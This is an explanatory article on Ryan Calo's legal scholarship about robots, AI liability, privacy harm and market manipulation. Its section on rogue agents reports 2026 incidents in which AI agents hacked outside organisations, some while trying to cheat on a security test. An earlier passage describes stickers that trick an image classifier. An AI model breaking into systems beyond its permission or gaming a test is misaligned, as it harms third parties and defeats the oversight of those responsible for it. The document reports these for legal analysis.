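# Ryan Calo on robotics law, AI policy and regulating AI for the harm it does now

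## Who Ryan Calo is and how he thinks law should examine a technology

Ryan Calo is an American law professor at the University of Washington who writes about robots, privacy and artificial intelligence. In a widely read 2015 article, he argued that robots unsettle the law in ways the internet did not. More recently, he has urged lawmakers to regulate AI for the injuries it already causes and to stop organising policy around existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Both positions draw on his view of what a lawyer ought to find out about a technology before proposing a rule for it, which he set out in a short book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025).

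Calo was director for privacy and robotics at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society before he moved to the University of Washington in 2012. He now also holds posts in the university's information school and its computer science school. He co-founded the Tech Policy Lab there, and later the Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. He also helped found We Robot, the main North American conference on robotics and AI law. He has appeared before the United States Senate four times, according to his publisher's author note, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

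Lawmakers consult him partly because they have few other sources of advice. Calo told UW News that when a senator asks an aide about deepfakes or augmented reality, the aide calls some experts, reads newspaper articles and talks to industry, in no particular order. He wrote the book for those aides as well as for students and junior scholars. A newcomer to the field once asked a mailing list of internet law professors for a book on how the work is done, and the only suggestion was Laurence Tribe's *Channeling Technology Through Law*, from 1973.

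### What lawyers get wrong about technology

Calo defines technology as artifacts and systems, physical or digital, that people make to change human affordances. An affordance is what a thing makes it possible for a person to do. The definition is deliberately narrow. Many philosophers would also count a recipe or a factory routine as technology, and some legal scholars describe law itself that way. Calo does not say they are wrong, but he focuses on made things because he thinks they cause the legal puzzles, and on affordances because a change in what people can do is a reason for legal concern.

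Calo thinks lawyers go wrong about technology in three ways. One is that they treat new technology as inevitable and assume the law's job is to deal with the consequences. His usual counterexample, which he assigns to undergraduates every spring, is the Amish. The Amish ask whether a device fits their values of community and service before they accept it, and sometimes they settle for an older version. Amish furniture makers need to call their customers, so they keep a shared telephone outside the home, where it will not draw people away from their neighbours. Calo wants students to notice that a society can choose to refuse a technology or change it, though he isn't recommending that they live as the Amish do.

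Lawyers also suppose that technology is impossible or unwise to regulate. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, separates two versions of this belief that Calo attacks: that new technology is too complicated for lawmakers, and that it moves too fast for them. A third worry is that rules will stifle innovation. In *Law and Technology*, an episode of the podcast Future Knowledge, Calo answers the worry about speed with two historical examples. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and then repealed the ban, and governments agreed a treaty on outer space within years of the first satellite. Both examples were slower than he makes them sound. The two amendments were nearly fifteen years apart, not ten as he says, and the space treaty came a decade after Sputnik, which would be a very long wait in AI. They do support his narrower claim that delay is often a matter of political will.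 His better answer is that lawmakers can draft broad standards. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to police "unfair and deceptive" practices, and a standard that broad needs no amendment when a new product comes out.

The last mistake concerns responsibility. "Technology means someone else not present is participating", Calo writes, but courts tend to look at whoever was present. In his example, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the employee Uber had hired to monitor the car, who had looked away. Federal investigators found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision-avoidance system to test its own. Calo accepts that the employee was at fault. But her lapse took seconds, after hours of sitting in a car that drove itself, while Uber made its decision through meetings and emails, with all the time it needed.

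### Four steps, tried on augmented reality

The method is meant to correct these habits. Calo describes it as an exercise to do before writing, and says an article need not follow its order. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), an interview with Justin Hendrix, he works through it for an aide to a senator whose constituents are worried about augmented reality, which overlays digital images on what a person sees.

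To **define the technology**, the aide asks what separates augmented reality from earlier technologies and from its own components, and which of its features are essential. Then she has to pick a scope. Pokémon Go, the display in a fighter pilot's visor and the ghosts in a haunted-mansion ride are all augmented reality, and a sensible rule for one may be silly for the others.

**Envisioning a technology's effects** means asking who it will affect and what they will be able to do, or no longer be able to do. Calo considers this the hardest step and borrows most heavily for it, drawing on scenario planning, value-sensitive design (an engineering practice that builds stated human values into a product from the start), and technology assessment (expert study of a technology's likely effects, done for lawmakers before the effects arrive). He is trying to get around the Collingridge dilemma, in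 which nobody knows enough to regulate a technology well early on, but by the time they do, it is entrenched and its makers have lobbyists. Woodrow Hartzog, who reviewed an early version of the book's second chapter for Jotwell, compares the dilemma to waiting for an avocado to ripen. In that chapter, Calo criticizes his own field for spending decades rediscovering what scholars in science and technology studies, the academic study of how societies and technologies shape each other, already knew.

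One step in Calo's method is to analyse the law against a stated normative baseline, the standard by which the author judges an outcome good or bad. Wu lists three options: restoring the position before the technology came along, advancing some older goal such as efficiency, or arguing for a new settlement. Calo complains that lawyers love telling people what they ought to do but rarely say where the "ought" comes from. When he applies this step to augmented reality, it leads him to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Tort law focuses heavily on the physical, but someone who tampers with what another person sees can do harm without touching anyone.

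Calo's general point is that people choosing a legal response to a technology have many options besides banning it everywhere or leaving it alone. Daniel Gervais, reviewing the book for Jotwell in May 2026, reports Calo's proposal that courts treat "contemporaneous alteration of the perceived environment" as a wrong people can sue over. A city or a single state can also try out a rule, and an agency can apply a broad standard it already has. Another option is soft law, which means principles, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty.

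On Future Knowledge, Calo gave an example of how the baseline can affect a legal conclusion. It concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps for a user. If agents relieve people of unpaid form-filling and hours on the telephone, and their developers can point to accepted precautions, Calo would lean towards negligence, under which a developer pays only for harm that follows from a failure to take reasonable care. If agents mostly put people out of work and move wealth to the richest, he sees less reason to spare developers strict liability, under which they pay however careful they were. A lawyer who cared only about efficiency could accept the same facts and choose differently. This is a fair argument for making people declare the baseline, though it doesn't settle which baseline is right.

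### Nevada's driverless-car law

Calo's best case for the first step comes from Nevada. In April 2011, while A.B. 511 was still in committee, he welcomed the bill in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011), but called its definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear, "even circular". He wrote that automation comes in degrees, and that surely nobody intended the state to test and certify a self-parking Lexus. The bill passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1. That June, Calo noted in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (2011) that it was apparently the first law anywhere to sanction driverless cars.

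Nevada's legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to "drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator", according to the digest in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*. *NRS 482A.020* (2011) defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". By Calo's account, Google's lobbyists had brought the idea for the law to the state. The definitions suited Google because the computer in its car did all the driving. But a computer that parks a car, keeps it in lane or matches its speed to the traffic ahead is also doing what a driver would do. Calo says luxury carmakers realised this only after the governor had signed the law. Their lawyers warned that ordinary models might now need special plates and a $10 million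 bond, and Nevada had to repeal the law within a year and start over.

Nevada took longer than that to fix the definition, and did so in two stages. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) took effect in March 2012. In it, the department interpreted the statute as excluding parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar systems, unless the car could also do all the driving without continuous human monitoring. It also set the bond for testing at $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars. The legislature did not replace the definition until June 2013, and the new wording, in *NRS 482A.025* (2014), has much the same list of exclusions. Calo remembers helping with the rewrite while he was at Stanford, which he left in 2012, so he probably has the department's rule in mind. He is off on the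 dates and the bond, but he is right that legislators fitted a definition to one company's product and then had to rewrite it.

At a March 2013 hearing, the carmakers' trade association explained the new definition to the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation, according to the *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013). The association used the same bill to protect its members from liability for cars that other firms had converted. It also asked for a $5 million bond to keep hobbyists from building autonomous vehicles in their garages. Google's representative said the company's lawyers had not finished their analysis. One industry's idea of the technology thus replaced another's, which falls short of what Calo means by careful definition.

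He sees the same thing in state laws on delivery robots. He says that the robot maker Starship went from state to state asking for permission to use the sidewalks, and that legislators granted it with definitions that roughly described Starship's own robot, down to its weight and six wheels.

### The drone on the table

In March 2013 Calo testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about police drones. He remembers that an innocuous little quadcopter, which could fly for only 15 minutes, sat on the table throughout and became everyone's point of reference, even though people feared what aerial surveillance in general would make possible. The hearing transcript, *The Future of Drones in America* (2013), partly supports his account. The aircraft weighed two pounds and belonged to a Colorado sheriff's office, and the head of the drone industry's trade association gestured at the table while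 assuring senators that police would mostly fly small machines. But the senators looked beyond the quadcopter more than Calo suggests. Patrick Leahy, the chairman, asked about hours of tracking by larger drones, and Amy Klobuchar asked about facial recognition and radar that sees through walls. Calo himself talked about drones with chemical sensors, "not the ones here on the table".

His complaint applies more to the legislation than to the hearing. In the *Written Statement of Ryan Calo* (2013), he warned that the draft federal bills covered only unmanned aircraft and would miss other machines, such as robots that climb the sides of buildings. He says state legislators later copied the aviation agency's definition of a drone and so left out many newer ways of watching people from a moving machine.

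In a 2011 essay, *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*, Calo argued that existing privacy law would do little to stop domestic drones. But he thought the sight of them overhead might finally give Americans a concrete picture of a privacy violation and push the law to catch up, as the snapshot camera had in 1890. The essay is slightly at odds with the book, because in the essay he was counting on a vivid object to capture people's attention.

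### Who would do the examining

Calo closes the book with the reforms he would like and puts two of them first. One is to bring back something like the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body of experts that advised Congress from 1972 until a Republican majority abolished it in 1995, just as the internet was opening to commerce. Calo often wonders what the internet, and now AI policy, would look like if the office had survived. He made a related proposal in 2014 in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings. He grants that others have taken up part of the work, including the Congressional Research Service, the technologists at the Federal Trade Commission and the engineers who go to Capitol Hill on fellowships, but he does not think that together they replace the office.

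The other reform is legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, because they are usually the ones who discover what is wrong with a product. Outside researchers caught Volkswagen's cars running cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. But when New York University researchers tried to document problems with political advertising on Facebook, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter. The second step of the method, envisioning a technology's effects, depends on such people because nobody can do it well if the firm that sells the technology holds all the data.

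Reviewers like the book mostly because it can be taught. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, says it supplies the systematic method the field had long lacked, and Gervais is grateful that it slows scholars down. Both also find similar gaps in it. Gervais wanted more on power and inequality, and Lavrenteva observes that Calo acknowledges feminist theory and political economy but builds the framework largely on affordances. Wu objects that the belief that technology is ungovernable has held back the United States more than the European Union, which legislated, as Calo himself notes. Wu also objects that the framework's final step compares government action only with inaction, which leaves out rules that other people make. Volunteer moderators on Reddit, Wu points out, made some of the earliest organised attempts to control AI-generated content online.

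The complaint about power is the most serious of these, and Nevada is good evidence for it. Calo spotted the weakness in the definition about two months before the governor signed the bill, by asking what the words covered. His warning, in a Stanford blog post, did not get the bill fixed, and carmakers with lobbyists later had the law changed on terms that suited them. A standing assessment office might have given a warning like Calo's more weight, but the old one answered to Congress, so Nevada would have needed its own.

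## Why Calo thinks robots unsettle the law

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) gives Calo's answer to an objection that anyone who proposes a law of robots needs to address. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who also taught law in Chicago, raised it against internet law in his keynote at an early conference on the field in 1996. He said internet law was not really a distinct subject and compared it to "the law of the horse." Many people sue over horse sales, veterinary care and kicks, but he argued that a course on those cases would be shallow and that its students would miss the general principles that decide them.

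Under Calo's test, a technology deserves separate study if its arrival in ordinary life forces systematic change in law or legal institutions, whether to preserve an existing balance of values or to replace it. New statutes alone are not enough, so Calo did not think the robot-specific laws that dozens of American states already had settled whether robotics qualifies. Railways pass the test because they arguably helped to make negligence a general measure of liability. Radio passes because Congress set up an agency to manage it, which grew into the Federal Communications Commission.

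Engineers usually define robots as machines that sense the world, process what they sense and act on it. Calo argues that embodiment, emergence and social valence are three "essential qualities" of robots that the internet lacks. He left out conscious machines because in 2015 he saw little sign that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He also thought other scholars underrated how hard it would be for the law to deal with such machines. For example, a machine with the rights to reproduce and vote could copy itself until it swamped the electorate, so somebody would have to decide which right to take away.

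The novelist Cory Doctorow applied Easterbrook's complaint to robots. According to the University of Washington's account, he could not think of a legal principle for either robots or computers that would not be just as useful for the other. Calo disagreed with Doctorow too, but to make his case he has to show that each quality strains a particular legal doctrine.

### Embodiment

Calo thinks programming distinguishes robots from other things that can injure people and break things, such as bullets. Courts have dealt with injuries at a distance for centuries. But two physically identical robots can behave quite differently because of a small difference in their code, and the code may have come from a corporate laboratory or a teenager's bedroom.

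American law has been lenient toward software makers and websites. Under the economic loss doctrine, people generally cannot sue in tort for purely financial loss, and courts used it to limit claims for lost data. Nobody thinks of suing Microsoft because Word froze and lost a manuscript. In 1996 Congress gave websites even more protection with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a site as the publisher of what its users post. Calo thinks both protections were politically possible because only information was at stake. The free-speech case for Section 230 does little for a company whose robot starts a fire. More speech may be the remedy for bad speech, he remarks in a footnote, but "the solution to arson is not more fire." And the economic loss doctrine does not bar a claim for a broken arm.

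Embodiment also complicates product liability, which makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Courts have mostly confined the rule to tangible products. For example, a publisher did not have to pay when readers relied on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, which misidentified poisonous ones. Courts could treat software that a robot's owner downloads as a tangible product or treat it like the encyclopedia, and Calo does not claim to know which they will choose.

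### Emergence and the car in the garage

Emergence is useful behaviour that a system's makers did not specify and could not predict in detail. Calo prefers the word to "autonomy" because he sees no benefit in pretending that a robot intends anything. Engineers want emergence because it lets them train a system towards a goal instead of writing out every behaviour, and the system may find a solution no person would have thought of.

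Robots are awkward for courts because courts assign blame based on whether somebody knew, or should have known, what would happen. Criminal courts look for a guilty state of mind, and tort courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Even *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine meant to help plaintiffs who cannot explain an accident, requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused it. If several robots from several makers help diagnose and treat a hospital patient, perhaps nobody has exclusive control.

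The 2015 article illustrates the point with a household robot that hurts someone while cleaning or delivering a package. Calo gives a more memorable example in *Is the law ready for driverless cars?* (2018), a column for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM. A manufacturer sells a hybrid driverless car with an excellent safety record. Its designers set it to seek greater fuel efficiency and let it experiment with its own systems, within the rules of the road. About a month after release, one car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and carbon monoxide kills everyone in the house. In the version he told for Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, the owners had forgotten to plug the car in.

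If the relatives sue, their claim has to be against the manufacturer, because the owners are among the dead and did nothing wrong, and the car is not a person. To prove negligence, the relatives must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, which a court judges by the dangers a reasonable designer would have anticipated. These designers say they thought about crashes and the car running out of fuel, but never imagined this. If the court believes that nobody in their position would have imagined it, there was no precaution they ought to have taken.

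Calo argues that strict product liability may fail too, even though it doesn't require proof of fault. The plaintiff still has to prove proximate causation, which requires that the defendant could have foreseen at least the category of harm. In his example, a demolition company has to pay if vibrations from its explosives bring down a nearby parking structure, however careful it was. But in 1954 a Washington court refused to make a company pay after vibrations from its blasting led mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. If the garage deaths are as unforeseeable as what the mink did, the relatives have nobody to sue and are among those Calo calls "victims without perpetrators".

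The car is a weaker example than the mink because the accident is less strange. Engines running in closed garages have killed people for as long as there have been cars. A court could well define the category of harm as poisoning by exhaust fumes, and it might expect designers who let software start an unattended engine to foresee that. The mink court asked whether the harm was among the risks that make blasting dangerous, and exhaust is plainly among the risks of an engine. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how broadly the judge describes the harm, and Calo offers no rule for that.

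Calo keeps the claim narrow. He says the common law will handle ordinary driverless-car crashes "just fine", and he has little patience with the puzzle about which pedestrian a car should hit. In 2015 he suggested that in the rare case that is truly unforeseeable, courts might give foreseeability a smaller role and manage risk more as environmental and financial regulators do. He also raised the idea of a new misdemeanour for deploying a machine capable of causing a specific harm, if that harm then happens. This would be a considerable change, because criminal courts rarely convict people of anything serious unless they had a guilty mind.

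### Social valence

People react to robots as if they were social beings. During the Iraq war, a soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. Under tort law, someone hurt while saving a person can recover damages from whoever created the danger, but someone hurt while saving a possession, or even a pet, cannot. Courts can defend this distinction by saying that few people risk their lives for a hat. The distinction is harder to defend if people predictably form deep attachments to machines.

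Courts sort the world into persons and things. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window, they look at the owner's safety practices, but if a man jumps out, they ask whether he was doing his job. Calo thinks robots will push courts towards a category "halfway between person and object". The robot ethicist Kate Darling has argued for protecting social robots from abuse, partly because people who tolerate cruelty to lifelike machines may become more callous. Her chapter appeared in *Robot Law* (2016), which Calo edited with Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr.

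Calo first worked this out in his writing on privacy. In *Peeping HALs* (2010), he argued that a machine can intrude on people without collecting anything about them. Privacy lawyers usually ask who gathered information and what they did with it. But people behave differently when they feel watched, and a robot in the living room can make them feel watched even if it records nothing. He later cited an experiment in which researchers put a picture of eyes over an honesty box for coffee. People paid more, and the effect was as large in the ninth week as in the second. That is decent evidence that the feeling persists, although the cue was a photograph, so a robot isn't needed to produce it. Calo also cites an opposing view from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks researchers have overrated how far people treat computers as social actors.

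### What judges have made of robots so far

Calo looked for evidence in old cases. For *Robots in American Law* (2016), he and his research assistants searched thousands of decisions, by Vice's account, and chose nine to study. In some of them, courts had to decide whether toy robots represented something "animate" under import tariffs, whether robots could "perform" within the meaning of a tax on performance halls, and whether a salvage team possessed a shipwreck that it had visited only with an unmanned submarine. Not all the cases support his view that robots unsettle the law. For the shipwreck, the courts extended the existing concept of possession by devising a four-part test for "telepossession" that is still in use, according to the Strauss Center at the University of Texas.

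Calo worries more that judges picture a robot as a machine that does exactly what it is told. According to the project description in the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, "If this view were ever true, it no longer is." Calo also discussed this picture in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016), which is about judges who use "robot" as a figure of speech for a person without discretion. A judge who thinks of robots this way will look for the human who gave the order, but no human gave the order in the garage case.

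*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), which Calo wrote with four colleagues, describes another mismatch between robots and the law. Some of them had shown that small alterations to a stop sign could make an image classifier, of the kind a driverless car might use, classify it as a speed limit sign. Legislators wrote the hacking statutes for break-ins to computers, and putting stickers on a sign doesn't involve one. If courts leave such tricks outside the statutes, some dangerous sabotage may escape them, and manufacturers will have less reason to defend against it. But applying the statutes to these tricks may frighten off the researchers who find such weaknesses.

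### Immunity and a commission that would not regulate

Calo's earliest proposal favoured manufacturers. In *Open Robotics* (2011), he argued that home robots would flourish as personal computers had if anyone could write software for them. But a company that sells such a robot cannot know what its customers will make it do, and could be sued for any of it. It might sensibly sell a closed, single-function robot instead. He therefore proposed limited immunity for makers of open platforms, so that they would not be liable for what users did with their robots, much as federal law protects websites and gun manufacturers.

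In 2015 Calo still wanted open robots but wrote that Congress would be "hard pressed" to grant immunity where people could get hurt. The immunity proposal is also in tension with his later worry about victims without perpetrators, since it would shield the defendant with the most money. Calo had looked at insurance for robots in the same 2011 article, and some scheme of that kind would have to compensate the victims.

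His other proposal was a Federal Robotics Commission. The Brookings paper that sets it out opens with Toyota drivers who said their cars had accelerated by themselves. Some experts suspected the software, and the Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA to investigate. They cleared Toyota and blamed human error. Calo expected other agencies to keep having the same trouble, because the federal government divides responsibility for robots by where they operate. One agency handles drones, another cars and a third surgical robots, so none of them learns much about robots in general. The commission would lend its expertise to agencies, courts and states, but it would not write rules for roboticists, which he told readers of Stanford CIS "would be premature".

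Congress has not created a federal robotics commission. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* raised a libertarian objection, warning that advisory bodies tend to grow into something more. Calo's own historical example gives that argument some support. He cites the Federal Radio Commission as a precedent for building an agency around a technology, and a footnote in the 2015 article quotes Tim Wu of Columbia Law School describing its successor as one of industry's "most useful tools of domination".

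### Balkin's objection

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied within months in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He calls Calo's account of the problems "just terrific" but rejects the idea that a technology has essential qualities. He argues that what matters about a tool depends on how people use it, which keeps changing. Thirty years earlier, someone might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet's essence might have seemed to be anonymous messages that crossed borders freely, but by 1999 people were worrying about filtering and surveillance.

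The objection is strongest against embodiment. Balkin argues that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already chosen to limit liability for other kinds of harm. If they had chosen differently in the 1990s, a robot's body would matter less. He also points out that several of Calo's own examples have no body, including the trading programs behind the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Harm to the securities markets can be catastrophic even when no one is physically injured.

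Balkin also thinks social valence is too narrow an idea. People let a robot stand in for a living thing in some respects and for some purposes, usually without mistaking it for one, and take the status back when it suits them. He calls this the substitution effect. An army makes a substitution when it sends robots because they have no grieving families, and so does a firm when it buys machines because they won't join a union. Software can be a substitute as easily as a robot can, since people associate speech with humanity even more than they do movement.

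Emergence stands up best to criticism. Balkin accepts it, agrees that it is a better word than "autonomy", and broadens its meaning. In his view, behaviour becomes unpredictable because systems learn, but also because many people write the code, outsiders modify it and updates arrive overnight. He expects companies to exploit this by taking credit for anything valuable their machines produce and blaming unpredictability when the machines do damage.

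Calo can give up the word "essential" without losing much. He had already written that lawyers should care about the experiences a technology makes possible rather than its exact architecture, and his later definition of technology, which is based on affordances, is even closer to Balkin's view. The doctrines he examined are under strain either way, but he loses a reason to think that the strain is specific to robots.

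### The argument over rogue agents

A 2026 dispute is a good test of this because it concerns software with no body. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. Calo described this conduct as concerning "emergent behavior" in UW News' *Q&A* (2026). Reporters and lawyers immediately asked who would pay. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in the law. With federal legislation moving slowly, lawsuits were one of the main ways for victims to get redress soon, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

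The Trump administration was counting on those lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own, and nobody is sure whether a court should blame the model's developer or its business customer. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that agents might commit acts the law would punish in a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, goes on to call for three changes.

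On intent, this is the gap Calo described in 2015, when he wrote about conduct that would be criminal if a person did it but that nobody had intended. His point about foreseeability fits less well, although Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, tells insurers that AI strains tort law over foreseeability and causation, which is almost exactly Calo's diagnosis. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a security test when they broke into another company's systems, and it is much less surprising for a hacking agent to hack someone than for a mink to eat its young. Each publicised incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Calo raised this possibility himself when he asked whether a robot's owner might be liable the second time it hurt someone, as a dog's owner is for the second bite.

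Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have since taken the dog comparison further. They borrow from medieval English animal law and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A city's error-prone chatbot is a Pomeranian, an AI system that helps prioritise emergency-room patients is a pit bull, and a dangerous agent with no accountable owner is a wolf. Only the wolf creates the problem Calo describes, a victim without a perpetrator. OpenAI's agents behaved dangerously, but everyone knew they belonged to OpenAI.

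Negligence requires fault, so if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders, a company can take that care, cause harm anyway and owe nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that case. Two proposals in Congress differ on this. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would have to pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay however careful they had been. If Calo is right about the mink, a victim whose injury was of an unforeseeable kind could still go uncompensated under Trahan's draft, unless the drafters also deal with the foreseeability requirement.

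Victims are worse off when the system that harms them has no body. Calo expected physical injury to push courts to act, because judges dislike leaving an injured person with nothing. Judges feel less pressure to help a company that loses data or money, and the economic loss doctrine he described may block its claim. Doctorow looks more right than he did in 2015, since the hardest current case of emergence is a computer problem. But Calo had allowed for borderline cases by treating "robot" as a matter of degree. He imagined a figure projected into a room, run by a program that could talk to visitors and order takeaway on credit, and wrote that denying that such a system acts on the world would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism".

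Some people would prefer an engineering solution to a legal one. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software architecture, in which one computer has to send requests to another, can constrain an agent better than rules written for humans. The break-ins of 2026 raise doubts about that view, because the agents got into computers without the owners' permission.

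Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law, thinks much of the legal discussion starts from a pun on the word "agent". In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, owes them loyalty and can pay damages. Software is not a person and can do none of this. She calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", a description Mik (2026) quotes with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott would still borrow the rule of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent speaks for a company. Mik doubts this is necessary, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway.

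That works well when a company offers a chatbot to the public. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia treated Air Canada's bot as part of the airline's website, and that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as Google's own expression. Both tribunals identified a defendant without relying on a robot's physical form or creating a new legal category.

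Calling the agent a tool works less well for a stranger whose server it has broken into. The stranger can then identify whose tool it was, but people do not automatically pay for everything their tools do. Usually they must have meant the harm or been careless, and the developer will deny both. DeMott and Calo agree that software has no intentions, but they disagree about its unpredictability. On Mik's reading, DeMott considers it legally irrelevant, while Calo thinks it is the reason a court may be unable to connect the harm to anyone.

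## The harms Calo wants AI law to address now

Most of the harm Calo wants lawmakers to address comes from systems that do roughly what their owners want, such as charging a customer more or cutting spending on benefits. This harm is more ordinary than the garage deaths and the rogue agents, which are hard for courts because nobody intended or foresaw the injury. His essay for newcomers to AI policy surveys these ordinary problems and raises many more questions than it tries to answer.

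### Five areas, and the word "policy"

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) begins with justice and equity. Some police forces decide where to patrol using maps that are supposed to predict crime, and he says this leads to disproportionate harassment of African Americans. Yet police do not routinely use the same techniques to predict which officers will use excessive force.

Governments broadly agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over a decision to kill, but they don't agree on what that means. It might be enough for a person to watch a screen, or the person might have to choose the target. Calo also reports the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's worry that armies will put soldiers into the process mainly so that somebody can take the blame.

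Safety and certification raise the question of how safe is safe enough. Members of Congress have suggested welcoming driverless cars once they drive more safely than people. Calo asks whether that means safer than people driving unaided or safer than people with the latest safety features, and whether the car has to be safer on average or in all conditions.

His fourth area is privacy and power. The Supreme Court has held that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in contraband such as illegal drugs. In theory, then, the government could let software search everyone's data as long as it looked only for crimes. Calo wonders whether people want to live with perfect enforcement, even if the software made no mistakes.

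The last area is taxation and lost jobs. If self-driving lorries replace their drivers, more people will need public support while the government collects less income tax, because robots do not pay any.

Calo chose questions that academics and policymakers had already given sustained attention. His list is therefore a good guide to what experts were discussing in 2017, but a poor way to find harms that nobody is studying yet. Under safety, he did include cybersecurity, which matters now, and mentioned a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended a network without human help.

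Calo chose to call all this "policy" because he distrusts the usual alternative, "ethics". People disagree about ethics at the most basic level. As he puts it, "both Kant and Bentham get to say 'should.'" Even if everyone agreed, a company would face no penalty for dropping a principle that had become expensive. He thinks the few companies that dominate AI will prefer ethical standards to binding rules for that reason.

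A code of ethics can also do damage. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued the National Society of Professional Engineers, arguing that a canon of ethics barring certain bidding practices restrained trade. Calo suspects that AI companies could similarly cite a principle of privacy as a respectable reason not to share their training data.

Calo doesn't oppose ethical principles, and he found the people he met at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, sincere. But he returned to the complaint in a 2021 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*. The carousel is the principles and pledges that organisations keep issuing while the law stays the same. In 2017 he wanted governments to hire experts, study the effects of AI and fix particular legal doctrines. He did not call for a general AI statute, and thought it might be unwise to pass one so early. He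 used the word "policy" because it leaves room for new laws without requiring them.

### What counts as a privacy harm

American courts usually want a plaintiff to show an injury, and the misuse of data rarely causes a visible one. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), Calo tried to define this injury by dividing privacy harm into two kinds. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception that someone is observing you, which the living-room robot in his earlier work causes. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. He compares subjective harm to assault, which in law is the fear of being struck, and objective harm to battery, which is the blow itself.

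The definitions separate harm from wrongdoing. A person can feel watched when nobody is watching, and so suffer a harm that no one committed. A voyeur violates someone's privacy but doesn't harm them in Calo's sense if they never find out and he never uses what he saw. Many people would find that hard to accept. But the category of objective harm fits commercial AI well, because it depends on how a company uses information and doesn't require a leak or a person spying. Some General Motors drivers suffered an objective harm when insurers received their driving records without the drivers' consent and then charged them higher premiums.

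### Finding the weak moment

Calo's fullest account of such a harm builds on work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, two law professors who coined the term "market manipulation" in 1999. They argued that firms would profit from the predictable mistakes behavioural economists had shown people make, and that competition would push out firms that held back. Their example is a price of $9.99, which people read as further from $10 than it is. The idea was popular with academics, but regulators barely used it. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) suggests this was because the stakes were low, since a shopper only paid a little extra or bought something on impulse.

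Calo argued that the stakes would rise because people increasingly shop through devices that somebody else designed. The device records what each customer looked at, bought and almost bought. The firm controls everything the customer sees, from the contract terms to the screen layout. Because people carry their phones everywhere, the firm can also choose when to make an offer. Calo thought a phone put everyone, all day, in the position of a householder visited by a door-to-door salesman. Regulators had long treated door-to-door selling as a special problem because the householder has no chance to get into a critical frame of mind before the salesman arrives.

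A company with millions of transaction records can look for the weaknesses of individual people. Psychologists had found a few dozen common biases by guessing at each one and testing it on volunteers. A company can instead search its records for patterns in when people act against their own interests, without starting from a theory. Calo expected this to turn up thousands of biases, some of them peculiar to a few people. Advertisers, who had mostly used data to decide what to sell to whom, could now also use it to choose the kind of pitch that a particular person finds hardest to resist.

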